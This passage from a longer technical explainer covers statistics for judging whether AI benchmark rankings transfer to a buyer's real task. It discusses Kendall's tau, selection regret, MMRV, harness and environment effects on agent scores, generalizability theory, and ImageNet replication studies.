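*Kendall's tau* counts pairs of models. Call a pair concordant if the proxy and the target put it in the same order, and discordant if they put it in opposite orders. With *C* concordant and *D* discordant pairs,

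*τ* = (*C* − *D*) / [*n*(*n* − 1)/2].

Five models make ten pairs. The proxy wrongly ranks A above both B and C but orders the other eight pairs correctly, so *τ* = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6.

*Decision accuracy* is the share of pairs in the right order, here 80%. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used it in *DataDecide* to judge whether small training runs could identify the better of two training datasets. Without ties, decision accuracy equals (*τ* + 1)/2, so it carries the same information as tau on a different scale. Random guessing would get about 50% of pairs right, so 80% is less impressive than it may sound.

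None of these figures tells the company what it loses by trusting the proxy. *Selection regret* does:

regret = (best target score) − (target score of the proxy's winner).

The proxy ranks A first, but A resolves 54% of problems and B resolves 61%. The regret from choosing A over B is 7 percentage points, or 700 more unresolved cases a month among 10,000 customers.

Regret depends only on the winner. *Mean maximum rank violation*, or MMRV, covers the whole list but still counts target points. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, proposed it because rank correlations penalize swapping two nearly equal systems as heavily as swapping a good one and a bad one. For each system, take the largest target gap among the pairs that the proxy misorders, then average over systems:

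MMRV = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> max<sub>*j*</sub> |*t<sub>i</sub>* − *t<sub>j</sub>*|, where *j* runs over the systems the proxy misorders with *i*.

A system with no misordered pair counts as zero. Among misordered pairs, the largest gap is 7 points for A and B (with each other) and 6 for C (with A). The MMRV is therefore (7 + 7 + 6 + 0 + 0)/5 = 4 points. Robotics papers such as *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) now report the MMRV alongside a correlation.

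### Which measure for which decision

Viola (2026) proves in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* that a published MMRV limits how large the regret can be. If the proxy ranks the wrong system first, that system and the true best system each add at least the regret to the sum used to calculate the MMRV. So if no systems tie for the top proxy score, regret is at most *n* × MMRV / 2. In the example, this limit is 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 points, and the actual regret is 7.

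Correlations give much weaker guarantees than MMRV. With five systems, an MMRV of two points is enough to keep regret to at most five points, while a Pearson correlation would have to reach about 0.9995. With fifteen or more systems, one can still choose the worst possible system even when the correlation is 0.9.

These are worst cases, and real proxies usually do better. Viola cites a 1949 result from personnel selection that supports using correlation. If test scores and job performance together follow a bell curve, the average gain from hiring by the test is proportional to the correlation. The evidence on which statistic best tracks actual regret is mixed. In 32 sets of machine-translation results, Viola ordered the automatic metrics by their regret when choosing a system for each task. The median tau between that order and the order by MMRV was 0.52, compared with 0.32 for Pearson correlation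 and 0.56 for decision accuracy. For methods of predicting which neural-network design will work best, correlation did better than MMRV.

A proxy can have an MMRV of zero on every task and still favor the wrong system when one must be chosen for all tasks. Suppose F scores 90 and 40 on two target tasks and G scores 50 and 60, so F has the better average. A proxy gives F 60 and 20, and G 55 and 70. It orders the systems correctly on each task, so its MMRV is zero on both, but it gives G the higher average. Choosing G lowers the average target score by 10 points. Computing MMRV on the averages, as in the five-model example, avoids this problem.

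| Decision | Measure | In the five-model example |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast how many problems each model will resolve | Average gap between proxy and target scores | 19.6 points |
| Estimate target scores from proxy scores with a straight-line formula | Pearson correlation | 0.84 |
| Keep an ordered list of fallbacks | Kendall's tau or decision accuracy | 0.6 or 80% |
| Buy the proxy's winner without further tests | Selection regret | 7 points |
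| Try the proxy's top two with customers and buy the better one | Regret after that trial | 0 points |
| Compare several proxies when large misorderings matter most | MMRV | 4 points |
| Recommend a proxy to buyers who will have different subsets of these models to choose from | Largest target gap in any misordered pair | 7 points |

### Close rivals and wide fields

Seven of the ten pairs include D or E, and the proxy orders all seven correctly. It orders only one of the three pairs among A, B and C correctly, so *τ* for those three is (1 − 2)/3 = −0.33. The company was never likely to buy D or E, so the overall *τ* of 0.6 greatly overstates how well the proxy ranks the options it is choosing between.

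*Range restriction* is the drop in a correlation when the cases all come from a narrow range. Conversely, adding very weak systems can raise a correlation. Suppose the company adds five models that score below E on both tests and rank in the same order on each. Tau rises from 0.6 to 0.91 and decision accuracy from 80% to 96%. The MMRV halves to two points, because it is an average over systems, but the regret is still 7. Viola's ceiling also stays at 10 points, which is a good reason to publish the number of systems along with the MMRV.

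AI models have improved so quickly that models released several years apart differ widely in ability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmark results, cites a test with results from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Opus 4.5 in 2025, and notes that models so far apart in time will rank in a similar order on almost any benchmark.

The company should therefore also compute agreement among the models it might actually buy. It should fix that shortlist before seeing the target results, because choosing the models afterwards could make the proxy look better or worse than it is. Agreement is harder to interpret on a short list, though. Li and colleagues point out that when systems perform almost equally, small differences, often noise, can change a Pearson correlation drastically. A tau of −0.33 among three models also doesn't prove that the proxy is misleading, because a random order would score that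 low or lower half the time.

### Ties and small numbers

If A and B had both scored 81 on the proxy, their pair would be neither concordant nor discordant. A common version of Kendall's measure, tau-b, allows for this:

*τ<sub>b</sub>* = (*C* − *D*) / √[(*N* − *N<sub>p</sub>*)(*N* − *N<sub>t</sub>*)],

where *N* is the number of pairs, *N<sub>p</sub>* the number tied on the proxy and *N<sub>t</sub>* the number tied on the target. It comes to (8 − 1)/√(9 × 10) = 0.74. Decision accuracy stays at 80%, because Magnusson and colleagues' formula counts a proxy tie as a wrong call when the target has a winner. The regret would be zero or 7 points, depending on which of the two the company bought. Viola assumes the worse choice, but another analyst might take the average, so a report of regret should state its rule for ties.

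With only five systems, there are 120 possible orderings, and 14 of them agree with the target at least as well as this proxy does, so a random order would reach a tau of 0.6 about 12% of the time. The usual 95% confidence interval for the Pearson correlation of 0.84 runs from about −0.15 to 0.99. It assumes the five systems are a random sample from a larger, bell-shaped population, which is doubtful because a company picked them by hand.

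The scores are uncertain as well. If each model had dealt with 200 customers, the margin of error on B's 7-point lead over A would be about 10 points, so the proxy's apparent mistake might not be one. An analyst can estimate the effect of this uncertainty with the bootstrap, which redraws the test items and customers at random, with repeats allowed, and recomputes tau and regret each time. The spread of results shows how much chance in the items and customers could have changed tau and regret for these five models, but not how well the proxy would do on a sixth.

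Differences between systems have to be large relative to this kind of noise. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) measured how far apart models' scores were on each benchmark and how much a single model's score varied near the end of its training. Neither measure alone predicted decision accuracy well, but their ratio accounted for 63% of the variation in it between benchmarks.

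### Removing general ability

*Partial correlation* estimates how well proxy and target would still agree among models of equal general ability, which can raise both scores. If *g* is a measure of that ability, then

*r<sub>pt·g</sub>* = (*r<sub>pt</sub>* − *r<sub>pg</sub>r<sub>tg</sub>*) / √[(1 − *r<sub>pg</sub>*²)(1 − *r<sub>tg</sub>*²)],

where *r<sub>pt</sub>* is the ordinary correlation between proxy and target, and the other two are their correlations with *g*. Suppose proxy and target correlate at 0.84 across 40 models, and each correlates with *g* at 0.9. The partial correlation is (0.84 − 0.81)/0.19, or about 0.16, with a 95% interval from −0.17 to 0.45. With only five models the interval would run from about −0.95 to 0.97, so the method needs a large field.

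The measure of general ability should not include the proxy. Epoch AI notes that each of the many benchmarks in its capability index correlates with the index because it helped to produce it. An analyst would have to recompute the index without the proxy before using it as *g*. A noisy index causes the opposite problem, because it leaves some general ability in the result.

Task difficulty can inflate a correlation in a similar way when researchers pool results from several tasks, as *H2RBench* (Xiao, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) does for robot-training methods. Every method does worse on a hard task, so a proxy can agree well with the target just by giving hard tasks low scores. Viola found a pooled correlation of 0.93 between an automatic checker of web agents and the true results. Giving every agent the task's average success rate would have produced a correlation at least as high, without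 distinguishing one agent from another. Computing the correlation within each task and then averaging across tasks removes the effect.

Even with a partial correlation of 0.16, the company could still use the proxy to reject weak models, since general ability matters for customer support too, but a general index would work about as well. The proxy would be little help in choosing between two models of equal general ability.

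## How can one test whether a ranking holds across environments?

A rank correlation or a regret measures how well a ranking carried over from one set of tests to one target. The support company's environment will keep changing after it chooses a model, as customers bring new kinds of problems and engineers rewrite the harness. To find out whether its ranking would hold through such changes, the company has to test the candidates in several environments and work out how much of each difference in results comes from the models and how much from the test conditions.

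### What can vary around a system

Most recent measurements concern agents, which are models that work through a task in steps and use tools along the way.

Any test uses a sample of tasks, and another sample might favour another system. In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) tested five models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks of four kinds, such as finding a fact in a long patient history. For each model and kind of task, they compared the best harness with the runner-up, then redrew the tasks at random to see how uncertain the lead was. Only 2 of the 20 leads were too large to be explained by the choice of tasks. Technical trouble can also change the sample. According to Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, when it evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models. The 23 missing problems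 could change a model's score on the full set by up to 4.6 percentage points.

A change of domain can have a larger effect on rankings. *AgentVQA* (2026), which tests whether models understand images well enough to act on them, reports that its ranking of models had a Spearman correlation of 0.67 with their ranking on a general test of visual reasoning, 0.59 with one on science questions and 0.44 with one on charts. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark of agents that diagnose industrial machines, where the pass rate was 84.1% for bearings and 42.7% for motors. The pass rate also fell from 80.6% to 48.6% when testers rewrote requests in the vague style of a machine operator. These results show that scores changed, but the agents' ranking might have stayed the same.

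Researchers have studied the harness most. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects cases in which changing the harness moved one model's score on software repair by 11 points, 15 points and, on a small version of the test, nearly 48 points. Some of these gaps may reflect how carefully testers connected the harness to the benchmark. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one.

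Other comparisons found that the harness affected performance much less. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev) tested two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks. The harness changed a model's pass rate by at most 8 points, but it changed the amount of text the model processed per solved task by a factor of up to 40. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) found that three models kept the same order in all three harness settings on long AI research tasks.

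Limits on time and memory penalize slow systems. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied Terminal-Bench, where an agent solves tasks by typing commands into a terminal. Under the standard time limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's own harness, Codex, than in another harness, Terminus-2. Most of the gap disappeared when the limit was 32 times as long, so Terminus-2 had mainly been slower. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that lifting both the time and memory limits raised scores on the same benchmark by about 5 to 10 points.

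Results also differ when nothing changes except the random choices a model makes as it writes. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified problems and found that a score from a single run per problem varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run chosen. Scores on small tests vary more. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), an identical rerun on 15 customer-service tasks raised a model's score from 73.3% to 86.7%, half the largest change that any harness produced in the same experiment.

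Graders make mistakes as well. Buchanan's team found faults in 28 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks, and in over half of these the instructions and the grading code disagreed. One test failed any agent that changed a database file by a single byte, a rule the instructions never mentioned. After repairs, the scores of 19 agents moved by up to 12 points and their ranks by up to three places, although the old and new rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.958. The repairs also dealt with outdated software and tight memory limits, but grading corrections on five tasks accounted for most of the change in pass rates on the repaired tasks. A language model can also be a less reliable grader than a person. In the machine-diagnosis benchmark, the model grader's chance-corrected agreement was 0.61 on 30 tasks, while human experts agreed with each other at 0.74 to 0.82.

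### Separating the system from its environment

Statisticians describe such results by splitting each score into parts. For system *s* in environment *e* on run *r*,

score<sub>*ser*</sub> = *μ* + *S<sub>s</sub>* + *E<sub>e</sub>* + *I<sub>se</sub>* + noise<sub>*ser*</sub>.

Here *μ* is the overall mean, *S<sub>s</sub>* is how much better or worse than average the system is across all environments, and *E<sub>e</sub>* is how easy the environment is for all systems. The interaction *I<sub>se</sub>* is the extra advantage or disadvantage this system has in this environment. The noise is the variation from one run to the next.

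If two systems, 1 and 2, run in the same environment, the difference between their scores is

(*S*<sub>1</sub> − *S*<sub>2</sub>) + (*I*<sub>1*e*</sub> − *I*<sub>2*e*</sub>) + (difference in noise).

The overall mean and the environment effect cancel out as long as both systems face the same environments. A harder set of customers can lower every model's score by 20 points without changing the order. Only the interaction and the noise can make the worse system come out ahead. If a supplier tests its own model on easy requests and a rival's on hard ones, the environment effect stays in the comparison.

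Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, provide a striking case from 63 tasks in a later version of Terminal-Bench.

| Harness | Claude Opus 5 (%) | GPT-6 Astra (%) | GPT's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1 | 49.2 | −7.9 |
| openJiuwen | 41.3 | 54.0 | 12.7 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9 | 52.4 | 17.5 |
| PI | 30.2 | 60.3 | 30.2 |

In OpenHands and PI alone, the four scores average 49.2. GPT averages 5.6 points above that mean and Claude 5.6 below, while scores average 4.0 points above it in OpenHands and 4.0 below in PI. With no interaction or noise, GPT would lead by 11.1 points in both harnesses. Interaction and noise together add 9.5 points to Claude in OpenHands and GPT in PI and subtract 9.5 from the other two pairings, which is enough to put Claude ahead in OpenHands.

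Each model tried each task once, so those 9.5 points include noise. Claude's lead in OpenHands comes from only five tasks and could be luck. But luck alone is very unlikely to explain a 38-point change in the gap between the models. *When Agents Fail* (2026) also found reversals when the harness changed.

The run records suggest how an interaction arises. PI lets a command run forever unless the model sets a time limit, and 34 runs across two benchmarks hung on a final command that never finished. GPT usually set a limit, so the lack of a default one did it little harm. OpenHands stops an agent that keeps repeating the same failed action. This rule ended 55 runs early, and in 48 of them Kimi K3 was resending an edit command without the new text. The rule would hardly affect a model that doesn't repeat failed actions like this.

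Wang and colleagues measured all the sources of variation at once by running every model in every harness three times. Averaged over their four kinds of medical task, the model accounted for 58% of the variation in scores, the harness for 12%, the interaction between them for 12% and run-to-run noise for 18%. But in searches of long patient histories, the harness and its interaction with the model together accounted for 40%. In clinical data tasks, which the agents rarely completed, noise alone accounted for 40%, slightly more than the model did.

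An interaction depends on which other systems are in the test. *Harness-Bench* (2026) compares ten models in seven harnesses, and leaving out one model cut another model's advantage in one harness from 4.6 points to 1.9. A company that drops a candidate should therefore recompute the interactions among the rest.

### More runs or more environments?

Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and three co-authors set out in a 1972 book, uses these parts to estimate how far one can trust a ranking. Suppose each system runs the same number of times in each of several environments. The reliability coefficient is then

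reliability = *V<sub>S</sub>* / (*V<sub>S</sub>* + *V<sub>I</sub>* / environments + *V<sub>N</sub>* / total runs),

where *V<sub>S</sub>*, *V<sub>I</sub>* and *V<sub>N</sub>* are the variances of the system effect, the interaction and the noise, and "total runs" counts one system's runs in all environments. The coefficient is 1 when the average scores reflect only lasting differences between systems, and 0 when they reflect none. The environment effect is missing from the formula because it cannot change the order.

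Suppose systems typically differ from the average by 4 points, a particular pairing of system and environment raises or lowers the score by about 6, and a single run is off by about 8. The variances are then 16, 36 and 64.

| Runs of each system | Interaction term | Noise term | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 in one environment | 36 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| Unlimited in one environment | 36 | 0 | 0.31 |
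| 1 in each of 20 environments | 1.8 | 3.2 | 0.76 |
| 5 in each of 20 environments | 1.8 | 0.64 | 0.87 |

Running each system 100 times in one environment does not average out the interaction between system and environment, because every run repeats whatever advantage or disadvantage that environment happens to give the system. Spreading those 100 runs over 20 environments raises reliability from 0.30 to 0.87. Even one run in each of 20 environments is far more reliable than any number of runs in a single environment.

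The square root of the coefficient is the correlation between a system's measured average and its true average over all such environments. For the two designs with 100 runs, this correlation is 0.55 and 0.93. If the scores follow a bell curve, the designs would put 69% and 88% of pairs of systems in the right order.

These numbers hold only if the 20 environments resemble a random sample of those in which the systems will run. Twenty lightly edited copies of one environment would provide little more information than one. The coefficient is also lower when the systems perform similarly. If *V<sub>S</sub>* were 4 instead of 16, the design with five runs in each of 20 environments would reach only 0.62.

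The formula also treats the interaction as an error, which is appropriate for a company that wants a model for many uses. A company with one settled help desk should want the model that performs best there, even if the interaction accounts for part of its advantage. It would do better to test models on that help desk than to average over environments it will never use.

### How reliable are agent leaderboards?

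*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam et al., October 2026) applied this theory to 22 agent benchmarks. Most of the data came from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton University project that holds 29,923 attempts at tasks by 54 models in 13 harnesses. The attempts cover nine benchmarks, which range from airline customer service to reproducing the results of scientific papers. The other 13 benchmarks, from a collection called Harbor Index, served as a check.

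An attempt either succeeds or fails, so the researchers modelled the odds of success instead of the average score. They also split the environment into tasks and harnesses. For a single benchmark, the reliability of its ranking of models is

*V<sub>M</sub>* / [*V<sub>M</sub>* + *V<sub>MT</sub>* / *T* + *V<sub>MH</sub>* / *H* + *V<sub>R</sub>* / (*TH*)],

where *T* is the number of tasks and *H* the number of harnesses. *V<sub>M</sub>* is the variance between models, *V<sub>MT</sub>* and *V<sub>MH</sub>* are the variances of the model's interactions with tasks and with harnesses, and *V<sub>R</sub>* is the variance of everything left over.

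Adding tasks shrinks every error term except *V<sub>MH</sub>* / *H*, so it helps when a model's standing depends heavily on which tasks it gets and does little when it depends on the harness. On these nine benchmarks, an unlimited supply of similar tasks would raise reliability by at most about 0.10. Online-Mind2Web, a test of using live websites, already has 300 tasks and a reliability of 0.148, which more tasks could raise only to 0.153. CORE-Bench Hard, with 45 tasks, was one of two benchmarks that could pass a reliability of 0.75 through extra tasks alone.

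The same leaderboards were more reliable for ranking complete systems, each a particular model in a particular harness. Reliability was 0.935 to 0.994 for systems, compared with 0.148 to 0.841 for models. A buyer who uses the whole system also gets any advantage that comes from its harness. A buyer who plans to use the winning system unchanged on similar tasks can therefore trust the ranking much more than one who takes only the model and builds a new harness, as the support company plans to do.

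Hardy and colleagues also estimated how similar the model rankings from two harnesses would be on the same tasks. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the estimates ranged from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard.

For someone choosing the best model for varied work, spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine benchmarks raised the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. The pooled estimates of model ability also agreed better with four outside benchmarks (mean Kendall's tau of 0.79) than a simple average of scores did (0.46). Each of those four comparisons involved only 6 to 20 models, and none of the improvements was clearly more than chance.

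The study's weak point is that each of its nine benchmarks had results from only two or three harnesses, usually a general-purpose harness and one built for that benchmark. That is too few to estimate precisely how much harnesses vary. On Online-Mind2Web, for example, the range for agreement between harnesses runs from nearly 0 to 0.58. The general result, that adding tasks cannot make up for untested harnesses, follows from the formula and does not depend on these estimates. The ceiling for a given benchmark is much less certain.

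### Three tests of rising severity

Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues want leaderboards to rank systems partly by how well they keep their rank on new material. They propose three tests that use AssetOpsBench, a benchmark for agents that help maintain industrial equipment such as chillers and pumps.

The least demanding test is to hold back a random share of the tasks, with the same mix of task types in both parts, and check whether the two parts rank the systems alike. Patel and colleagues write that "passes are uninformative, failures are damning", since the held-back tasks come from the same source as the rest.

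A harder test leaves out one domain at a time. Researchers rank the agents on all kinds of equipment but one, check whether the ranking holds on the kind they left out, and repeat until they have left out each kind once. The support company could rank models on billing, delivery and returns, then see whether the order holds for login problems.

In the most severe test, researchers rewrite each task without changing what has to be done. They rephrase the request, rename the equipment ("Chiller 6" becomes "Unit-CHX-06"), write dates differently or add irrelevant details. A system that can do the underlying task should do equally well on both versions.

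Patel and colleagues specified in advance which results would support their claim that leaderboard rankings do not transfer well enough, and promised to publish a refutation if the results went the other way. The Spearman correlation between old and new rankings should be below 0.85 in at least two of the three tests. In at least 10% of random splits, systems from the top three should drop out of the top five. Systems with high averages should tend to have less stable ranks, with a correlation above 0.2. Finally, ranking by their proposed score, which rewards stability, should change the top ten enough that fewer than 85% of the systems on at least one of the two lists are on both.

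Committing to thresholds is good practice, but some of these are easy to meet. Two top-ten lists that differ by one system share 9 of the 11 names that appear across them, and this overlap of 0.82 meets the threshold. Noise alone can also produce a correlation below 0.85. With the variances in the worked example but no interaction, two single runs would correlate at 16/80 = 0.2. A fair test would compare the correlation between environments with the correlation between repeated runs in the same environment.

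The best evidence so far comes from a 2025 competition on AssetOpsBench. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) reports that 149 teams registered, though only about two dozen got a public score above zero. All teams had to use the same language model. In the planning track, they improved the instructions for breaking a request into steps, and in the execution track, they improved the code that carries out the steps. The organizers scored entries on 11 public tasks, then ran each team's best entry on 11 hidden tasks about types of equipment the teams had not seen.

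| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Teams compared | 20 | 13 |
| Spearman correlation, public and hidden | 0.69 | −0.13 |
| Average change in score (points) | −11.3 | −1.4 |
| Largest change in rank | 8 | 9 |

In planning, the public scores predicted the order fairly well but were too high. Some of the gap was expected because the organizers picked each team's best public result, and the best of several attempts usually owes something to luck. In execution, the average score hardly changed, but the order changed substantially. A benchmark can evidently predict the average score well without predicting the ranking, although *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) found that, across eight benchmarks, rankings typically held up better than scores when the evaluation protocol changed.

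The execution result is very uncertain. Each of the 11 tasks is worth about 9 percentage points, and the 13 teams had only five different public scores. The public leader's fall from 72.7% to 45.5% means that it solved eight public tasks and five hidden ones. The 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.64 to +0.45, which allows for a moderately useful ranking, so the retrospective goes too far in concluding that public execution scores "carry no signal about hidden performance". Patel and El Maghraoui's later paper, which shares two authors with the retrospective, calls the result "suggestive only" and the evidence as a whole too thin to confirm their position. The hidden tasks were new and also involved new equipment, so the competition cannot show which of the two changed the ranking.

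The final winner also depended on the scoring formula. The organizers tried 80 combinations of weights and scales, and the official winner came first in only 44% of them.

Patel and colleagues also cite an analysis by the Exgentic project, which found correlations of 0.32 to 0.85 between rankings on six very different agent benchmarks. Low correlations are less worrying here than they would be between two halves of one benchmark, since a good programming agent need not be good at customer service. But they mean that someone who picks an agent from a single leaderboard is relying heavily on that benchmark resembling the job.

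### A protocol

The support company could test its ranking in the following steps.

1. **Say what the ranking is for.** The company decides whether it is choosing a model or a finished system, which candidates are on the shortlist, and how large a difference matters. It might decide to ignore anything under three points.

2. **Choose environments by how they differ.** It lists what is likely to change at the help desk, such as the type of request, the customer's way of writing and the harness, and picks environments that differ in those respects. A few contrasting ones are worth more than many similar ones.

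3. **Remove limits that the real job won't have.** The Terminal-Bench team did this for version 4.0 by running tasks with plenty of spare time and memory, then choosing limits that left the scores unaffected. If customers really will leave after two minutes, the time limit should stay.

4. **Run a small pilot.** Each model runs at least twice in each of a few environments. The results give rough values for the three variances, and the reliability formula then shows whether the rest of the budget should go to more runs or more environments.

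5. **Fix the thresholds before the main test.** The company writes down the measure of agreement it will use, the lowest value it will accept and what it will do if the ranking fails. The repeated runs from the pilot show how much agreement is possible given the noise.

6. **Run every model in the same environments on the same tasks.** Otherwise, a model may come out ahead because it had easier customers. If a run crashes for technical reasons, the company repeats it, and does so for all models by the same rule.

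7. **Resample environments as well as tasks.** In each round of the bootstrap, the company redraws the environments first, then the tasks within each one. If it redraws only the tasks, it learns how stable the ranking is in the environments it tested, but not in others like them. With three or four environments the answer will be rough, so the results for each one should be reported separately too.

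8. **Report the reversals that matter.** Two models that swap places by half a point need no comment. If model A leads by six points on billing and model B by five on returns, and both leads hold up under resampling, the company should say so next to the overall ranking. It could then choose according to which kind of request it gets more of, or send each kind to a different model.

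## Do model rankings carry over to new datasets and tasks?

Most buyers will rely on published scores instead of running such a protocol. These scores help only if models that lead on one dataset also tend to lead on others. Much of the early evidence comes from image classification, where research groups had competed for years on the same photographs.

### Rebuilding ImageNet

By 2019, researchers had spent almost ten years improving models on ImageNet, often adjusting them after checking scores on the test images, so the scores might have reflected tuning to those particular images. To find out, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set of 10,000 images in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They took photographs uploaded to the same website at around the same time as the originals, and paid online workers to check them under the original instructions.

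Accuracy on ImageNet fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. In a similar exercise with CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes, it fell by 3 to 15 points. The order of the models hardly changed, as these ImageNet examples show.

| Model | Original accuracy (%) | New accuracy (%) | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A | 82.5 | 72.2 | 4 | 1 |
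| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| Inception v3 | 78.0 | 66.1 | 23 | 24 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |

On the new images, PNASNet lost first place to a model that had been fourth. The two had been only 0.4 points apart on the old images, and both scored 72.2% on the new ones. Choosing PNASNet from the old ranking therefore led to almost no selection regret, even though the old scores did not accurately predict the models' accuracy on the new images.

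A straight line describes the ImageNet results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2.

If models' scores on the new dataset, plotted against their scores on the old one, fall on a line with a positive slope, the ranking stays the same no matter how much the scores drop. Two models swap places only if they deviate from the line by enough to close the gap between them, so most swaps are between models with similar scores.

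The slope also gives a clue to why accuracy fell. Each extra point of accuracy on the original test set went with about 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet images and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 images. If tuning on the old test images had inflated the scores, later models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest images from their pool of candidates, the models got almost exactly their original scores.

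Shirali and Hardt's *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* gives a related reason for lower scores on new images. ImageNet's makers had people look at each candidate image before accepting it, which favoured typical views of an object. When Shirali and Hardt chose images by their captions alone, models trained on ImageNet did significantly worse on those images.

### New tasks and new training data

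Recht's team tested trained models on more images of the same kind. Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2019), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, tested 16 networks on 12 image classification datasets. In some tests, they left the ImageNet-trained network unchanged and fed its output to a simple classifier. In others, they fine-tuned the network, continuing its training on the new data. Either way, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to do better on the other datasets. When they trained the networks from scratch, the ranking did not clearly hold on some small, older datasets.

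Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built *ImageNot*, a dataset designed to differ from ImageNet. It is the same size, with 1,000 classes of 1,000 images each, but shares no classes with ImageNet. A program picked images from the web by comparing their captions with dictionary definitions, and nobody checked the labels. The images differ enough that a network trained to tell the two datasets apart was right 97% of the time.

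Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine network designs from scratch on this new dataset, from AlexNet (2012) to ConvNeXt (2022). The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the best design was about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets. The researchers knew which order would make a striking result, so they decided in advance to give every design the same tuning budget, which limited their freedom to tune toward that order.

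ImageNot tested nine designs that were milestones from a decade of rapid progress, and order is easier to preserve among such designs than among close rivals. When the researchers trained the same designs on CIFAR-10, the margins of error overlapped for most of the best ones. They also retrained every network on a million new images, so the result is most useful to a research group choosing a design to train. The support company is buying a finished model, and ImageNot provides no direct evidence about how well a finished model's rank carries over.

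### Where ImageNet gains did not help

Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt later reported less encouraging results in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023). They took networks trained on ImageNet and tested them on six datasets that people had collected to solve practical problems, such as classifying satellite pictures or photographs from wildlife cameras. On several of these datasets, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy were not consistently better. On some tasks, data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) raised performance when a better network design did not.

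These networks ranged from 57% to 83% accuracy on ImageNet, so a narrow range of accuracies cannot explain the result. More likely, the practical images differ from ImageNet in more important ways than the images in Kornblith's earlier datasets do. This would also fit the ImageNot result, since every network there could learn from a million images of the new kind.

A better ImageNet score can even accompany worse results on another task. *DeepGaze IIE* (2021) describes models that predict where people will look in a picture, each built on a network trained on ImageNet. Predictions improved steeply from AlexNet to ResNet-50 and more slowly up to DenseNet-201, then got worse with networks that had still higher ImageNet accuracy. The researchers trained 20 copies of each model, so one unlucky training run doesn't explain the decline.

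Testers sometimes distort the images they already have to predict how models will perform in a new environment. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions. Models that performed better under artificial changes, such as added noise or simulated weather, often had little or no advantage on images that differed for natural reasons. A ranking that stays the same on blurred copies of a test set may therefore change on photographs from another source.

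### One general factor

A language model can attempt almost any task written in text, so testers usually run the same model on many benchmarks without retraining it. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) did this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice tests, in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. Kendall's tau between pairs of benchmarks averaged 0.52, which means that two benchmarks ranked two models in the same order about 76% of the time.

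Tests of the same subject did not always agree more closely with each other than with tests of other subjects. The two mathematics benchmarks had a tau of 0.55 with each other but averaged 0.64 with tests of common sense. A company choosing a model for calculations could get conflicting rankings from two mathematics tests.

To see what the benchmarks had in common, Zhang and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmark scores that varies most from model to model. If *g<sub>m</sub>* is model *m*'s value on this combination, its score on benchmark *b* is

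score<sub>*mb*</sub> = average<sub>*b*</sub> + *w<sub>b</sub>g<sub>m</sub>* + remainder<sub>*mb*</sub>,

where *w<sub>b</sub>* is how strongly benchmark *b* depends on *g*. If all the weights are positive and the remainders are small, every benchmark ranks the models in nearly the same order. The first combination accounted for 70% of the variation in scores, and the next two for 13% and 4%. Researchers usually interpret the first as general capability. In this data it rose with the amount of computing used to train a model.

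The remaining 30% could come from real differences in skill, such as one model being better at mathematics and another at reading. It could also come from noise, or from some models having been trained more on tasks like those in the benchmarks. The analysis also doesn't explain why some models do better at nearly everything, since larger size, more training data and better training data would each produce the same pattern.

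The 70% also depends on which models are compared. The models here ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), so their general ability varied greatly. If the models on a buyer's shortlist vary only a third as much in general ability but just as much in everything else, the variance from the general factor falls to a ninth, from 70 to about 8, while the other 30 stays the same. The factor then accounts for only about 21% of the differences, and the model that ranks best will vary much more from one benchmark to another.

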